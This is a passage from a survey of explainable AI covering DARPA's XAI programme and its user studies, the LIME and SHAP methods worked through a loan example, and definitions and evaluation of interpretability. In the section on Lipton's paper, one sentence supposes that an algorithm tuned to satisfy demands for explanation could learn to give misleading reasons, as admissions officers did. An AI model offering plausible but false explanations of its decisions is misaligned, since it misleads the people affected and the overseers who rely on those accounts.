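DARPA expected to fund eight to twelve teams to build explainable systems, at $800,000 to $2 million a year each, and one team to study the psychology of explanation. It chose eleven teams from universities and companies to build the systems. Daigle (2017), in *Team investigates artificial intelligence, machine learning in DARPA project*, put the four-year contract of the team led by the company Charles River Analytics at close to $8 million. Five of the eleven teams worked only on data analysis, such as answering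 questions about images, three worked only on autonomy, such as simulated drones and strategy games, and three did both.

The psychology team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC), reviewed research on explanation in psychology and the philosophy of science and advised the builders. William Clancey, from the MYCIN project, co-wrote one of the essays that set out the team's approach. The psychological side of the programme also produced the *DARPA XAI Literature Review* (2019), which cites a European "right to an explanation" of algorithmic decisions as evidence that the subject matters. That legal claim was made on behalf of people like the loan applicant, although the programme was designed for analysts and operators.

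DARPA had also asked the psychologists for a computational model to predict how well a given explanation would work. Gunning and colleagues admit that this was "a bridge too far". The team instead produced descriptive models of the stages between hearing an explanation and using a system well.

DARPA defined the programme's success by its effects on users, but stated in the call that the programme "emphasizes the development of new/modified machine learning techniques". It ruled out research on user modelling or theory of mind (how people understand other minds) for its own sake, although both affect whether an explanation succeeds. But it required each building team to pair machine-learning researchers with specialists in human-computer interaction, and to develop the model and the interface together, so the programme's psychologists were not the only people studying users.

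The work still emphasised technique. *Foundations of Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems* (2020), an outside survey published while the programme was running, describes the programme as largely focused on deep learning, and on post-hoc explanations and the reasons for specific decisions. This focus most directly serves the first part of DARPA's definition. Users might get a sense of a system's weaknesses from many explanations of single decisions, but experiments would be needed to show whether they do.

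### How DARPA planned to test explanations

Gunning and Aha rejected the idea of scoring an explanation automatically. They argued that the test must be how much it helps people, which requires psychological experiments. The framework of 2016 proposed five things to measure:

- **Satisfaction:** whether users rate the explanation as clear and useful.
- **Mental model:** whether users understand the system well enough to predict what it will do and judge where it is strong or weak.
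- **Task performance:** whether users make better decisions.
- **Trust:** whether users know when to rely on the system and when not to.
- **Correctability:** whether users can find and fix the system's errors, which DARPA marked as "extra credit".

The IHMC team linked most of these in a sequence. An explanation changes the user's mental model, a better mental model allows better performance, and the user's initial trust or mistrust becomes appropriate trust. An explanation could fail at any step. A user might enjoy it but learn nothing, or learn how the system works and still make poor decisions.

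The experiments were to compare four conditions. One group would perform a task with a system that explained every decision. A second would use the same system without explanations, so that any difference in performance would come from the explanations rather than the quality of the advice. A third would see only partial explanations, to show which features of the explanations mattered. A control group would use a leading system that was not explainable, to show whether making a model explainable had reduced performance.

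None of the five measures directly compares an explanation with what the model computes. Asking users to predict the system's behaviour checks this indirectly, since a false explanation should lead to wrong predictions, but it can miss errors. A loan officer who believed that the lender's model approved applicants on high income alone would still predict all four verdicts correctly.

In the second phase, which began in late 2018, evaluators at the US Naval Research Laboratory were supposed to set common test problems for all the teams. The programme dropped this plan because, according to Gunning and colleagues, it seemed more valuable to explore many approaches in many domains. The evaluators instead developed a system for scoring how well each team had designed its user studies. This probably improved the individual experiments, but without common problems nobody could say which of the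 three modelling strategies had worked best.

### What the user studies found

About 12,700 people took part in the programme's studies. Roughly 10,800 of them worked through an experiment unsupervised, for example on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk, and researchers guided the other 1,900 in person or by video call.

Turek lists the main lessons. Users preferred systems that gave explanations with their decisions over systems that gave only decisions. Explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for them to help, and they were more useful when the AI was wrong. The effort of interpreting an explanation could also worsen performance. The preference is the easiest result to overrate, because people may like explanations that don't improve their decisions. The lesson about difficulty is nearly circular as Turek words it, because it gives designers no way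 to tell in advance which tasks are hard enough.

At the research centre PARC, a team built a system called COGLE around simulated drones that deliver supplies in the mountains. Users had to decide which of two AI-controlled drones was better for a mission. Written explanations compared the drones' behaviour and attributed the differences to their competencies, which the team had established by experiment. Maps highlighted the risks. Stefik, Youngblood and Pirolli (2021) report in *Explaining autonomous drones* that explanations given after the decision helped users only slightly in learning to pick the better drone themselves. They suggest giving the explanation before the decision, when it can help with the choice at hand. This would change the explanation's purpose from teaching to advice, so success would not mean that users had learned to judge drones.

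A team at Oregon State University tested explanations of an AI that played a simple strategy game, controlling a tank and choosing which of four quadrants to attack. *From “No Clear Winner” to an Effective XAI Process* (Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment with 124 participants, none trained in AI. One group saw no explanations. Another saw maps of what the AI was paying attention to, a third saw bars showing the rewards it predicted for each action, and a fourth saw both. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted the AI's move, then saw what it did along with any explanation their group received. At the end they wrote how they thought the AI worked.

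Only the group with both kinds of explanation described the AI significantly better than the group with none. The reward bars helped people predict the AI's next move more than the maps did, but predictions in every group varied widely from one decision to the next, and the team found no evidence that any group improved with practice. The team would have drawn a different conclusion about which explanation was best if it had used only one of its two measures.

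The Oregon researchers then suspected that participants were spending much of their effort working out how to use the explanations. They adapted the After-Action Review, which the US Army devised in the 1970s to learn from exercises. Users predict what the AI will do, watch what it does, examine the explanation, and write down why they think it happened. In a later experiment, two groups used the same explanations to look for ten flaws in an AI's reasoning, but only one group followed the procedure. That group filed an average of 13.2 problem reports, against 6.3 for the other. It also found significantly more of the real flaws, and a larger share of its reports were correct. Dodge and colleagues conclude that explaining an AI is a form of education, and that treating an explanation as something to hand over may limit what it can achieve. Since both groups had the same explanations, the result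 also means that how well an explanation performs in a test depends partly on the instructions that come with it.

*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) describes how a team at Charles River Analytics trained an AI to play Amidar, an Atari video game in which the player covers a board while avoiding enemies. The AI played well and seemed to dodge enemies at the last moment. The team wanted explanations such as "it went west to avoid the enemy, and would have kept going if the enemy had not been there". But when they varied the situation, the AI did not react consistently.

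After much debugging, the researchers began to suspect that the problem was the AI, not their explanation method. They removed enemies, marked parts of the board as already visited, and moved the player elsewhere, and the AI's score fell sharply each time. It had memorised good moves for familiar situations. The team compared it to an actor who leaves the room because the script says so, and called its actions "fundamentally unexplainable". That seems too strong, because "it memorised this move" is a true causal explanation. The AI had no reasons involving enemies and goals, which the team was looking for and most spectators would have assumed, so saying that it moved to dodge an enemy would have been highly plausible but false.

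The same team had more success with StarCraft II, a strategy game. Participants defended a base and could hand half of their soldiers to an AI that was useful in some situations and harmful in others. Explanations improved participants' understanding of the AI and their joint results with it, and the team found no significant improvement without explanations. Druce and colleagues had simplified the game after an earlier attempt failed. A newcomer to AI had about an hour with the explanations, too little time to cover the behaviour of a more sophisticated player. The result is encouraging, but the researchers had carefully balanced the task so that explanations could help.

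A user can also understand a system and still be wrong about the world. Rutgers University and GE Healthcare tested a method that explains a diagnosis by showing similar X-ray images. The condition was pneumothorax, in which air escapes into the space around a lung. According to Turek, radiologists could predict the algorithm's answer better than they could predict whether the patient had the condition. This is a success if the measure is the user's mental model of the system, but a patient would care more about how well radiologists could identify the condition.

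### A name for work already under way

The phrase spread before any of these results existed. One of Gunning's slides from November 2017 shows 14 press headlines from the previous eight months, including a report from May that the software company Oracle was "quietly researching 'Explainable AI'". Gunning and Aha list workshops on the subject at major conferences on machine learning, AI and human-computer interaction. Gunning and colleagues describe the programme as a catalyst for research inside and outside it, which is fair, though they are not neutral judges. LIME and several other methods cited in the call were older than the programme. DARPA funded such work and gave it a common name, which covered models, interfaces and psychology from the beginning.

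The intended audience also grew. The call had focused on end users, but Turek's slides also include developers, who want fine detail to improve a system, and policymakers and regulators, who need to know whether its decisions are defensible and meet legal requirements. Gunning and colleagues conclude that there is no universal solution, because different users need different explanations. They also write that measures of how well an explanation works still need to become well established and easy for developers to use.

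## Machine-learning researchers: explanation as an output or property of a model, from 2016

DARPA's idea of explainable AI centred on an exchange between a system and its user. Many machine-learning researchers worked with a narrower idea. They treated an explanation as something a program could compute from a trained model, and interpretability as a property that models have to varying degrees. Two widely used methods, LIME and SHAP, compute explanations in this way.

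### LIME: a simple model fitted near one input

DARPA's 2016 call gave LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) as its example of model induction. The LIME paper, *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), first describes explaining a prediction as presenting words or images that help a person see how the parts of an input relate to the model's output. Its mathematics defines an explanation differently, as a model that is simple enough to show to a person and imitates the original model near a particular input.

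LIME first divides the input into parts that a person can recognise. In a text, the parts are words, even if the black box represents the text in a far less readable form. In a photograph, they are patches of similar pixels. LIME then creates thousands of variations by removing parts at random, which for a photograph means turning patches grey, and runs the black box on each one. Finally, it fits a simple model to the results, counting variations that resemble the original more heavily. The simple model is usually a weighted sum of a few parts, and the weights in that sum are the explanation. The method needs only the black box's outputs, so it works on any kind of model.

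In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

where f is the black box and π measures how close each variation is to the original input. L is the error of the imitation. To calculate it, LIME takes the difference between f and g for each variation, squares it, multiplies it by the closeness, and adds up the results. Ω is a penalty for complexity, such as the number of parts with a non-zero weight. Ribeiro and colleagues are careful to call Ω a measure of complexity "as opposed to interpretability", since the formula has no term for whether anyone understands g. It assumes that a short explanation is easier to follow than a long one.

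For the refused loan applicant, the parts are "no high income" and "no steady job". Removing a part means supposing that the applicant did have a high income or did have a steady job. There are only four combinations, so LIME would not need random samples. Suppose it gives almost all the weight to the applicant and to the two combinations that differ from the applicant in one respect. The best fit then passes through their scores of 40, 60 and 50:

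score ≈ 40 + 20H + 10S

A high income would add 20 points to this applicant's score, and a steady job would add 10. LIME would show these as −20 and −10, because it assigns the weights to the lack of each. The fit predicts 70 for someone with both, whose real score is 90, but it gives that person little weight because they are so different from the applicant.

Someone has to decide which combinations are near enough to count. If all four count equally, the best fit is 35 + 30H + 20S, and a steady job appears to be worth twice as much as before. This fit gives the applicant 35 points instead of 40, and it gives someone with only a steady job 55 points, enough for a loan that the lender would in fact refuse.

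Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that LIME cannot explain some model behaviour. If a model labels sepia photographs "retro", no list of patches can explain why, because the tint covers the whole image. If a model's output changes sharply even close to the input, no weighted sum will approximate it well, though LIME can measure and report the error.

The researchers tested LIME both with and without people. To check whether its explanations were faithful to the model, they trained classifiers that used at most ten features for any one product review, so they knew which features mattered. LIME recovered more than 90% of those features. They also simulated users who distrusted a prediction if it depended on features the researchers had marked as unreliable.

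In one experiment, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk compared two classifiers that sorted messages into those about Christianity and those about atheism. One had learned to rely on irrelevant clues such as message headers. It was right 94.0% of the time on messages from the same collection, but only 57.3% of the time on web pages about religion. The other, trained on cleaned data, scored 88.6% and 69.0%. The usual accuracy test would have favored the worse classifier, but workers who saw explanations from both were good at picking the better one.

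In another experiment, the researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, including two mistakes. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as a feature it might be using. After seeing explanations that highlighted the snow, only three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. No comparison group looked twice without explanations, so the experiment can't rule out that some students might have noticed the snow on a second look anyway. Still, the experiments suggest that LIME can expose a model that has learned the wrong thing, at least when the fault is this obvious.

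### SHAP: dividing a prediction among the inputs

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, go further in treating explanations as models. They write that a simple model is its own best explanation, but a complex one needs a separate "explanation model", defined as "any interpretable approximation of the original model". They show that LIME and five other methods produce explanation models of the same form, a starting value plus one number for each input. All six are therefore kinds of feature attribution and differ only in how they calculate the numbers.

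SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is based on the Shapley value, a method from cooperative game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. SHAP treats the model's inputs as the team and divides among them the difference between the model's output for one case and its average output.

Let v(T) be the model's average output when we know only the inputs in some set T. If there are M inputs, the share of input i is

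φ(i) = Σ [ |T|! (M − |T| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(T and i) − v(T) ]

The sum runs over every set T of the other inputs, including the empty set, and |T| is the number of inputs in T. The first bracket is the proportion of all possible orders of the inputs in which exactly the members of T come before i. The second bracket is the change in the average when we learn input i after learning those in T. The formula therefore gives the mean change in the average from learning input i, taken over every order in which we could learn the inputs one at a time.

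Suppose the lender's four kinds of applicant are equally common, so income and employment are independent. The average score is 60. If we learn that the applicant does not have a high income, the average falls to 45, halfway between 40 and 50. If we learn instead that the applicant does not have a steady job, it falls to 50, halfway between 40 and 60. If we learn both, it falls to 40.

| Order of learning | Change due to income | Change due to job |
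|---|---|---|
| Income, then job | −15 (60 to 45) | −5 (45 to 40) |
| Job, then income | −10 (50 to 40) | −10 (60 to 50) |
| Mean | −12.5 | −7.5 |

The shares add up to −20, the difference between the applicant's 40 and the average of 60. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They want an explanation to have two other properties, missingness and consistency. Missingness requires that an input absent from the case get a share of zero. Consistency requires that an input's share not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are. Using older results in game theory, they prove that among explanations of this additive form, only Shapley values have all three properties.

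LIME lacks this guarantee because its designers chose the measure of closeness and the penalty by judgment. In the loan example, the broad fit gave the applicant 35 points, which breaks local accuracy. Lundberg and Lee also derive the weights that would make LIME's fitting procedure return Shapley values, and call the result Kernel SHAP. It is an approximation, which models with many inputs need because the number of sets to consider doubles with each added input, from four sets for two inputs to more than a billion for thirty.

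The theorem guarantees a single answer only after someone has decided how to treat an input as unknown, and that decision depends on a comparison group. If everyone in the lender's comparison group had both a high income and a steady job, the starting value would be 90 and the same applicant's shares would be −30 and −20, which also satisfy all three properties. Assuming that income and employment are independent is another choice. Lundberg and Lee present this assumption as an optional simplification, and it would probably be false in a real population.

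### What the numbers tell the applicant

The lack of a steady job accounts for more than a third of the applicant's shortfall from the average, according to the Shapley shares. A steady job alone would not have changed the refusal, although an applicant could reasonably conclude from the shares that getting one would help. The slopes of 20 and 10 from LIME's tight fit could be misread in the same way.

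Both methods correctly explain the score, but the applicant asked about the refusal. We could instead apply SHAP to the verdict, counting an approval as 1 and a refusal as 0. Half of all applicants get the loan, so the average is 0.5. Learning the applicant's income lowers this by 0.5, whether we learn it before or after the job, and learning the job never changes it. SHAP therefore assigns −0.5 to income and 0 to the job, which removes the misleading suggestion. The mathematics doesn't determine whether to explain the score or the verdict, so someone has to choose first, and a developer used to working with scores may not notice the choice.

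LIME and SHAP also give different numbers for the same score. LIME's 20 and 10 show how the score would change if this applicant's circumstances changed one at a time, while SHAP's −12.5 and −7.5 show how much each circumstance contributed to the score being below average. Both kinds of explanation are legitimate, but they would look much the same in a bar chart. Disagreement between attribution methods later became a research subject.

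### Lipton's case against a single "interpretability"

Lipton (2016) pointed out in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that many papers called a model interpretable without defining the word. He argued that either everybody agreed on a definition nobody had written down, or the term was ill-defined and claims about it were only "quasi-scientific". He concluded that the term was ill-defined and that interpretability was "not a monolithic concept".

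Researchers wanted interpretability for different reasons, which caused some of the confusion. Many wanted trust, which could mean confidence in a model's accuracy, and ordinary testing can supply that. It could also mean willingness to hand over control, which depends on whether the model fails in cases that people would get right. Some researchers hoped to find hypotheses about causes in the world. Others wanted to give human decision-makers useful information, or to check that decisions were fair.

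Still others wanted to know whether a model would keep working when conditions changed. Lipton cites a model, described by Caruana and colleagues, that rated pneumonia patients as less likely to die if they also had asthma. This was true in the data, because hospitals treated those patients more aggressively. If a hospital used the model to decide who needed urgent care, patients with asthma would lose the treatment that had made them low-risk. All these aims arise when the score a model is trained to improve leaves out something people care about.

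Researchers also used the name for different properties. Lipton sorts them into transparency, which concerns how a model works, and post-hoc explanation, which may provide useful information without revealing how the model works. Transparency has several meanings. A model is simulatable if a person could work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and step has an intuitive meaning. A learning method is algorithmically transparent if, for example, it can be proved that training will always arrive at the same solution.

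A model can have one of these properties without the others. The lender's formula is simulatable and decomposable, but we cannot tell from the formula what method produced its weights. A weighted sum of thousands of inputs may come from a well-understood learning method, yet nobody could work through it by hand. Even a single weight can mislead, because vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk of flu depending on whether the model also includes signs of old age or weak immunity. Lipton therefore rejects the common claim that linear models are always more interpretable than neural networks, and argues that anyone who claims interpretability should say which kind they mean.

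People mainly give post-hoc explanations, since they can give reasons for a decision without showing how their brains reached it. Lipton treats this as a precedent for post-hoc explanations of models, but also warns that such explanations can mislead. Admissions officers have attributed decisions to qualities such as "leadership" when the real reason was discrimination, and an algorithm tuned to satisfy demands for explanation could learn to give similarly misleading reasons. Lipton also notes that little published work dealt with contestability, though an explanation that a person can dispute may be just what a refused applicant needs.

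### Three ways to evaluate an explanation

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) thought that claims of interpretability too often rested on the idea that "you'll know it when you see it". Adapting a dictionary entry, they defined interpretability as the ability "to explain or to present in understandable terms to a ...". They admitted that a formal definition of explanation "remains elusive" and focused mostly on how to test claims of interpretability.

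Like Lipton, they trace the need for interpretability to goals that nobody can fully write down. For example, a lender may want its model to be fair but be unable to turn every aspect of fairness into a formula. An explanation gives people a chance to notice what the formula missed. They see no need for an explanation where mistakes are harmless, or where long use has shown that a system works, as with machines that sort mail by postal code.

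They propose three levels of evaluation:

- **Application-grounded evaluation** involves real users and their real task. The lender might give explanations to its loan officers and measure whether they catch more of the model's errors. A useful comparison would be explanations written by people.
- **Human-grounded evaluation** involves people but simplifies the task. Volunteers might choose the better of two explanations, use an explanation to predict the model's verdict, or say what would have to change for the verdict to be different.
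- **Functionally-grounded evaluation** involves no people. Researchers choose something measurable, such as the number of rules in a model, as a proxy for the quality of an explanation.

The loan model shows why the level matters. A program could confirm that the Shapley shares add up correctly. But a volunteer who saw only those shares, when asked what would have led to an approval, might easily give the wrong answer, "a steady job".

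Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that the right level of evaluation depends on the research. Proxies make sense when a method is still immature or when experiments on people would be unethical. They are most appropriate once studies with people have shown that a type of model is understandable, because researchers can then concentrate on improving it. The evaluation should also match the claim, so researchers who say their method will help doctors should test it with doctors. It is hard to know which proxies predict success in which real tasks. To find out, Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest compiling a large table of how well each method performs on each task, but they concede that every entry would require an expensive experiment.

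### Later definitions

In their definition, Doshi-Velez and Kim refer to "a human" without specifying which human or what is to be explained. Later definitions filled these gaps in different ways.

*A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) defines an explanation as an interface between people and a decision-maker that is both an accurate proxy for the decision-maker and comprehensible to humans. The thing explained is the model or one of its decisions, and the audience is people in general. Requiring a proxy builds LIME's approach into the definition. This requirement would exclude Clancey's story about tetracycline and teeth, which is medically sound but does not stand in for anything MYCIN computed. The survey found that only a few papers took account of users' expertise, and that none had tested how long people needed to understand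 an explanation. Some papers measured the explanation's size instead, for example by counting rules or the levels of a decision tree.

*Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018), a survey partly funded by DARPA's programme, judges explanations by their interpretability and completeness. Interpretability means describing a system's internals in terms its users can understand, so it depends on what those users know. Completeness means describing the system accurately, so that people can anticipate its behaviour in more situations. A full list of a network's parameters and operations is therefore a perfectly complete explanation, even if nobody can follow it. Gilpin and colleagues also distinguish between explaining a network's processing, or why a particular input led to a particular output, and explaining its representation, or what information it contains. They consider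 it unethical to simplify an explanation to win trust if users cannot understand what the simplification leaves out.

Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, instead define their subject as using models for "the extraction of relevant knowledge about domain relationships contained in data". On this definition, the thing being explained is mainly the world, and the model is a tool for studying it. The knowledge has to be relevant to "a particular audience", so a doctor and a statistician may want different accounts of the same model. An account may be wrong because the model misrepresents the world or because the explanation misrepresents the model.

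In their 2019 survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Barredo Arrieta and colleagues define explainable AI relative to an audience. Given an audience, an explainable AI "produces details or reasons to make its functioning clear or easy to understand", so what is explained is how the system functions. They criticise DARPA's description of XAI for mentioning understanding and trust but not purposes such as fairness or causality, yet their own definition does not mention a purpose either. Because it is hard to measure objectively whether someone has understood, they count any means of reducing a model's complexity or simplifying its outputs as an XAI approach. This means measuring the model rather than the audience's understanding.

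Saeed and Omlin (2021), in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, defined explainability as providing insights to a targeted audience to fulfil a need. This definition includes the audience and the purpose but doesn't specify what the insights are about. Leue and colleagues (2026) specify all three, along with the context, and write that explainability is not a technical concept.

Researchers also disagree about how "interpretability" and "explainability" differ. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues call interpretability a passive characteristic of a model and explainability an active one, which includes anything the model does to clarify its workings. Gilpin and colleagues hold that every explainable model is interpretable, but not the reverse. Saeed and Omlin define interpretability as the degree to which the insights make sense to the audience. In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*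 (2022), Nauta, Trienes and colleagues treat the two words as synonyms so as not to exclude any work. In *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), Cynthia Rudin and colleagues object that mixing the terms hides the difference between explaining a black box and designing a model that needs no explaining. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) separates the terms by restricting "explainable AI" to methods that use a second, approximate model or a measure of each variable's importance. Under that definition, the lender's short table is interpretable AI but not explainable AI, whereas Barredo Arrieta and colleagues include transparent models in their survey of XAI.

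Most of these researchers still agree on the kind of thing they study, though less on what to call it. Except in Murdoch and colleagues' version, what is explained is normally some aspect of a trained model, and the explanation is normally something that a method produces or a design makes visible.

### Why tests without people suited the field

Proxies were more practical than experiments with people, which take time and money and usually need ethical approval. Doshi-Velez and Kim recognised that such experiments could be beyond a machine-learning researcher's resources. Computation takes less time and money. Even in 2016, LIME could explain a prediction made by 1,000 decision trees in under three seconds on a laptop. Anyone can also repeat a computed test on the same data and use it to rank a new method against an old one. Gilpin and colleagues thought methods like LIME were attractive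 partly because researchers can run the simple model, measure its size and error, and compare it with alternatives. Machine-learning researchers already measured progress by benchmark scores, so they could adopt such tests without changing their habits.

There is also a principled case for leaving people out of the evaluation, because a test of faithfulness should not depend on whether the model's reasons are good. Nauta and colleagues collect arguments that people favour simple explanations that match their expectations, and so penalise methods that correctly describe a strange model. For example, the classifier of wolves and huskies used snow to identify wolves. Someone asked whether that explanation looked sensible might mark it down, even though it correctly described what the classifier did.

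That argument justifies checking faithfulness by computer, but not using size as a measure of understanding. The one-line rule "approve every applicant with a high income" would score very well on brevity and agreement, yet an applicant with a steady job could not learn from it that the application fell only five points short. Whether that matters depends on what the applicant wants to know, which cannot be calculated from the model.

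Tests with people seem to have remained uncommon, though estimates vary widely. Nauta and colleagues examined 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at major conferences from 2014 to 2020. About one in five evaluated the method with users, and one in three offered only anecdotal evidence, such as a few examples that looked convincing. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to classify 617 papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. About 56% claimed to test faithfulness, and 11% included a user study.

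In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched the titles and abstracts of 18,254 papers on explainable AI for phrases such as "human evaluation" or "user feedback", and read the 253 that matched. Only 128, or 0.7% of the total, had tested an explanation with people. The true proportion is probably higher, because the search terms did not include "user study", one of the most common names for such an experiment. Suh and colleagues point out that even if they had missed nine in every ten such papers, the proportion would be only 7%. They also found that some of the studies with people were weak, and only asked participants whether they thought something was explainable.

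Faithfulness is therefore the nearest thing machine-learning researchers have to a common test, but they have not agreed on how to test it. When Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods, about 71% had used feature attribution, in 16 different versions. More of them had chosen a method because it was easy to implement (53%) than because rigorous research supported it (29%). Nearly a quarter had either not checked faithfulness or assumed it, and 44% said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. Moshkovitz and colleagues observe that methods also came before theory elsewhere in deep learning, but researchers there could see prediction scores rising. Work on explanation has produced many scores but no comparable sign of progress.

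## Human-computer interaction and social science: explanation as communication, from 2017

LIME's formula has no term for the person who receives the explanation. In *Explainable AI: Beware of Inmates Running the Asylum*, Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017), of the University of Melbourne, warned that explainable AI was likely to fail in many cases if it continued this way. The paper begins with the psychologist Denis Hilton's observation that explaining involves two parties: "Someone explains something to someone." Its subtitle refers to a book in which Alan Cooper complained that programmers design software for themselves instead of its users. Miller and his colleagues thought AI researchers were making the same mistake with explanations. The people who understand a model best are badly placed to judge whether an explanation would help someone who doesn't understand it.

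### A count of 23 papers

Miller and colleagues tested this suspicion on the reading list for a 2017 workshop on explainable AI. The organisers had asked researchers to suggest related papers for the workshop's website, and by 16 May the list had 23. Miller and colleagues had suggested none of them, so they had not picked papers to suit their argument. They excluded one because it surveyed psychological research on explanation, the kind of work they thought AI researchers were missing. They judged 17 of the rest to be about explainable AI and five to be off topic.

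They scored each paper on its use of social science and on its evaluation. For social science, a paper scored 1 if it cited research, backed by experiments with people, on how people explain things. It scored 2 if it also used such research to derive a method for generating explanations. For evaluation, it scored 1 if its own tests used data from studies of human behaviour.

| The 17 papers on topic | Scored 0 | Scored 1 | Scored 2 | Unclear or not applicable |
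|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use of social science | 11 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Evaluation with people | 10 | 4 | – | 3 |

The first row of the table differs slightly from the paper's text. In the text, four papers cited relevant social science and one of those four built a model on it, but in the table four papers scored 1 and a fifth scored 2. The appendix identifies the fifth as a survey, so it is a doubtful example of a new method. The count of four evaluations may also be too high, because it includes van Lent and colleagues' paper on Full Spectrum Command, and the soldiers' ratings of that game did not cover its explanations.

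Miller and colleagues called the scan illustrative and far from comprehensive, though they thought it matched their wider reading. Abdul and colleagues published a much larger citation analysis in 2018. Miller and colleagues also conceded that a low score did not mean bad research. Ribeiro and colleagues' LIME paper scored 0 for social science, but they had learned from their own experiments how people judge explanations. Miller and colleagues did not want every paper to include a human study, because they accepted proxies when a method was at an early stage.

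### What people do when they explain

Miller set out the neglected research in a much longer review, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), which appeared in a journal in 2019. It draws on a survey of more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. It covers everyday explanations of why a particular thing happened and mostly leaves out general scientific theories.

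Miller uses "explanation" for a product, as machine-learning researchers do, but also for two processes: the mental work of finding an event's causes and selecting some of them, and the social process of passing that knowledge to someone else. In Miller's terms, extracting a chain of causes from a model and displaying it is only causal attribution, because the recipient still has to work out an explanation from it. By this standard, a bar chart of SHAP values is only material for an explanation. Miller thought much existing research dealt with causal attribution, which is often the easiest part of the problem because the causes are already available in the model.

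People rarely expect to hear every cause of an event. The loan refusal depended on the applicant's income, the formula, the threshold of 55 and the lender's decision to use a model at all, but a person explaining it would mention one or two of these. Psychologists have found that people favour causes that are unusual, that someone could have controlled, or that came shortly before the event, and that they look further back when this leads to a human action. An applicant who hears "your income was too low" might therefore ask who set the threshold.

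Miller sums up another finding as "probabilities probably don't matter". He means partly that statistics explain less to people than causes do. "We refuse most people with incomes like yours" may be true, but it leaves the applicant wondering why. He also means that people judge an explanation not only by how likely it is to be true, but also by whether it is simple, useful, consistent with what they already know, and able to account for several things at once. In work Tania Lombrozo published in 2007, people disproportionately preferred simple explanations to more probable ones. These findings describe which explanations people accept, but do not by themselves show which ones a designer should give them.

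Explanations are also social, because the person giving one adapts it to what the listener seems to believe. Miller illustrates this with an invented conversation between a user and an image classifier. The user asks why it labelled a picture as a spider and not a beetle, and the classifier answers that the animal has eight legs, while a beetle has six. When the user asks how it knows, it highlights the legs it counted. When the user objects that an octopus can have eight legs too, it replies that it only classifies arthropods.

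Researchers were already treating explanation as conversation by 1991, when Moore and Paris had built software that could handle follow-up questions, but the approach has still not become standard. In *Explanations as Dialogues*, Mathur and Desai (2026) complain that researchers study explanations as static objects, while users meet them in conversations where timing, tone and earlier exchanges affect how well the explanations work.

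### Why this rather than that

Miller puts the most emphasis on the finding that explanations are contrastive. When people ask why something happened, they usually want to know why it happened rather than something else they had expected. Philosophers call what happened the "fact" and the expected alternative the "foil". Miller's example is "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door closed, but not if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain that too.

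The contrast can be between two properties of one thing, between two things, or between one thing at two times. A refused applicant who knows someone with a loan is likely to compare two people. The answer depends on who the other person is:

| Question from the applicant with neither | What differs | What makes the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Why did you refuse me but approve someone with a high income and no steady job? | Income | Income |
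| Why did you refuse me but approve someone with both? | Income and job | Income |
| Why did I score 40 when someone with only a steady job scored 50? | Job | Job |

In the first comparison, neither person has a steady job. A condition they share cannot explain why the lender treated them differently, so income is the complete explanation. In the second comparison, both income and job status differ, but a steady job alone would not have changed the verdict. Listing the differences is therefore not enough, because someone has to check which ones affect the outcome. The third comparison concerns the score instead of the verdict, and the job fully explains the difference.

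This also shows how a contrastive explanation differs from SHAP's. The average applicant and the approved applicant, who has a high income and no steady job, both score 60, which is 20 points more than the refused applicant. SHAP divides those points between income and the job because it compares the refused applicant with everybody. A contrastive explanation attributes all 20 to income because it compares the refused applicant only with the approved one.

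Contrastive answers are often easier to produce than complete ones, since the explainer needs to know only what differs between the two cases. The foil also shows which part of the system the person doesn't understand, but people often leave it unstated. A program could assume that "Why P?" means "Why P rather than not P?", but the philosopher Peter Lipton argued that answering this amounts to giving all the causes of P. The program therefore has to ask for the foil or guess it. Philosophers also disagree about whether every why-question has a foil. Miller reports that Van Bouwel and Weber think some questions come from plain curiosity about how a fact came about, and that the answer to these should be an unbroken chain of causes.

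*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) tested contrastive explanations on software agents that choose actions using explicit beliefs and goals. It reports that these explanations were significantly shorter than full ones, and that their median length did not grow as the full explanations got longer. Participants who read them reported higher trust and better understanding, but preferred them only in some scenarios. In some scenarios, people who read full explanations were less confident that the system was behaving correctly than people who had no explanation. Participants assessed their own understanding, so the study does not show how much they learned.

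### The question bank

These findings give designers principles, but do not tell them what the users of a particular product will ask. Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, asked people whose job includes finding out. (This is Sarah Miller of IBM, not Tim Miller of Melbourne.) They interviewed 20 design practitioners who worked on AI products at IBM, and used a list of questions that existing explanation methods could answer. The list had nine categories, several of them from Lim and Dey's earlier work on context-aware systems. Applied to the loan model, the categories look like this:

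| Category | The applicant's question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Whose past loans did the model learn from? | The formula does not show this |
| Output | What does a score of 40 mean? | Refusal, because it is below 55 |
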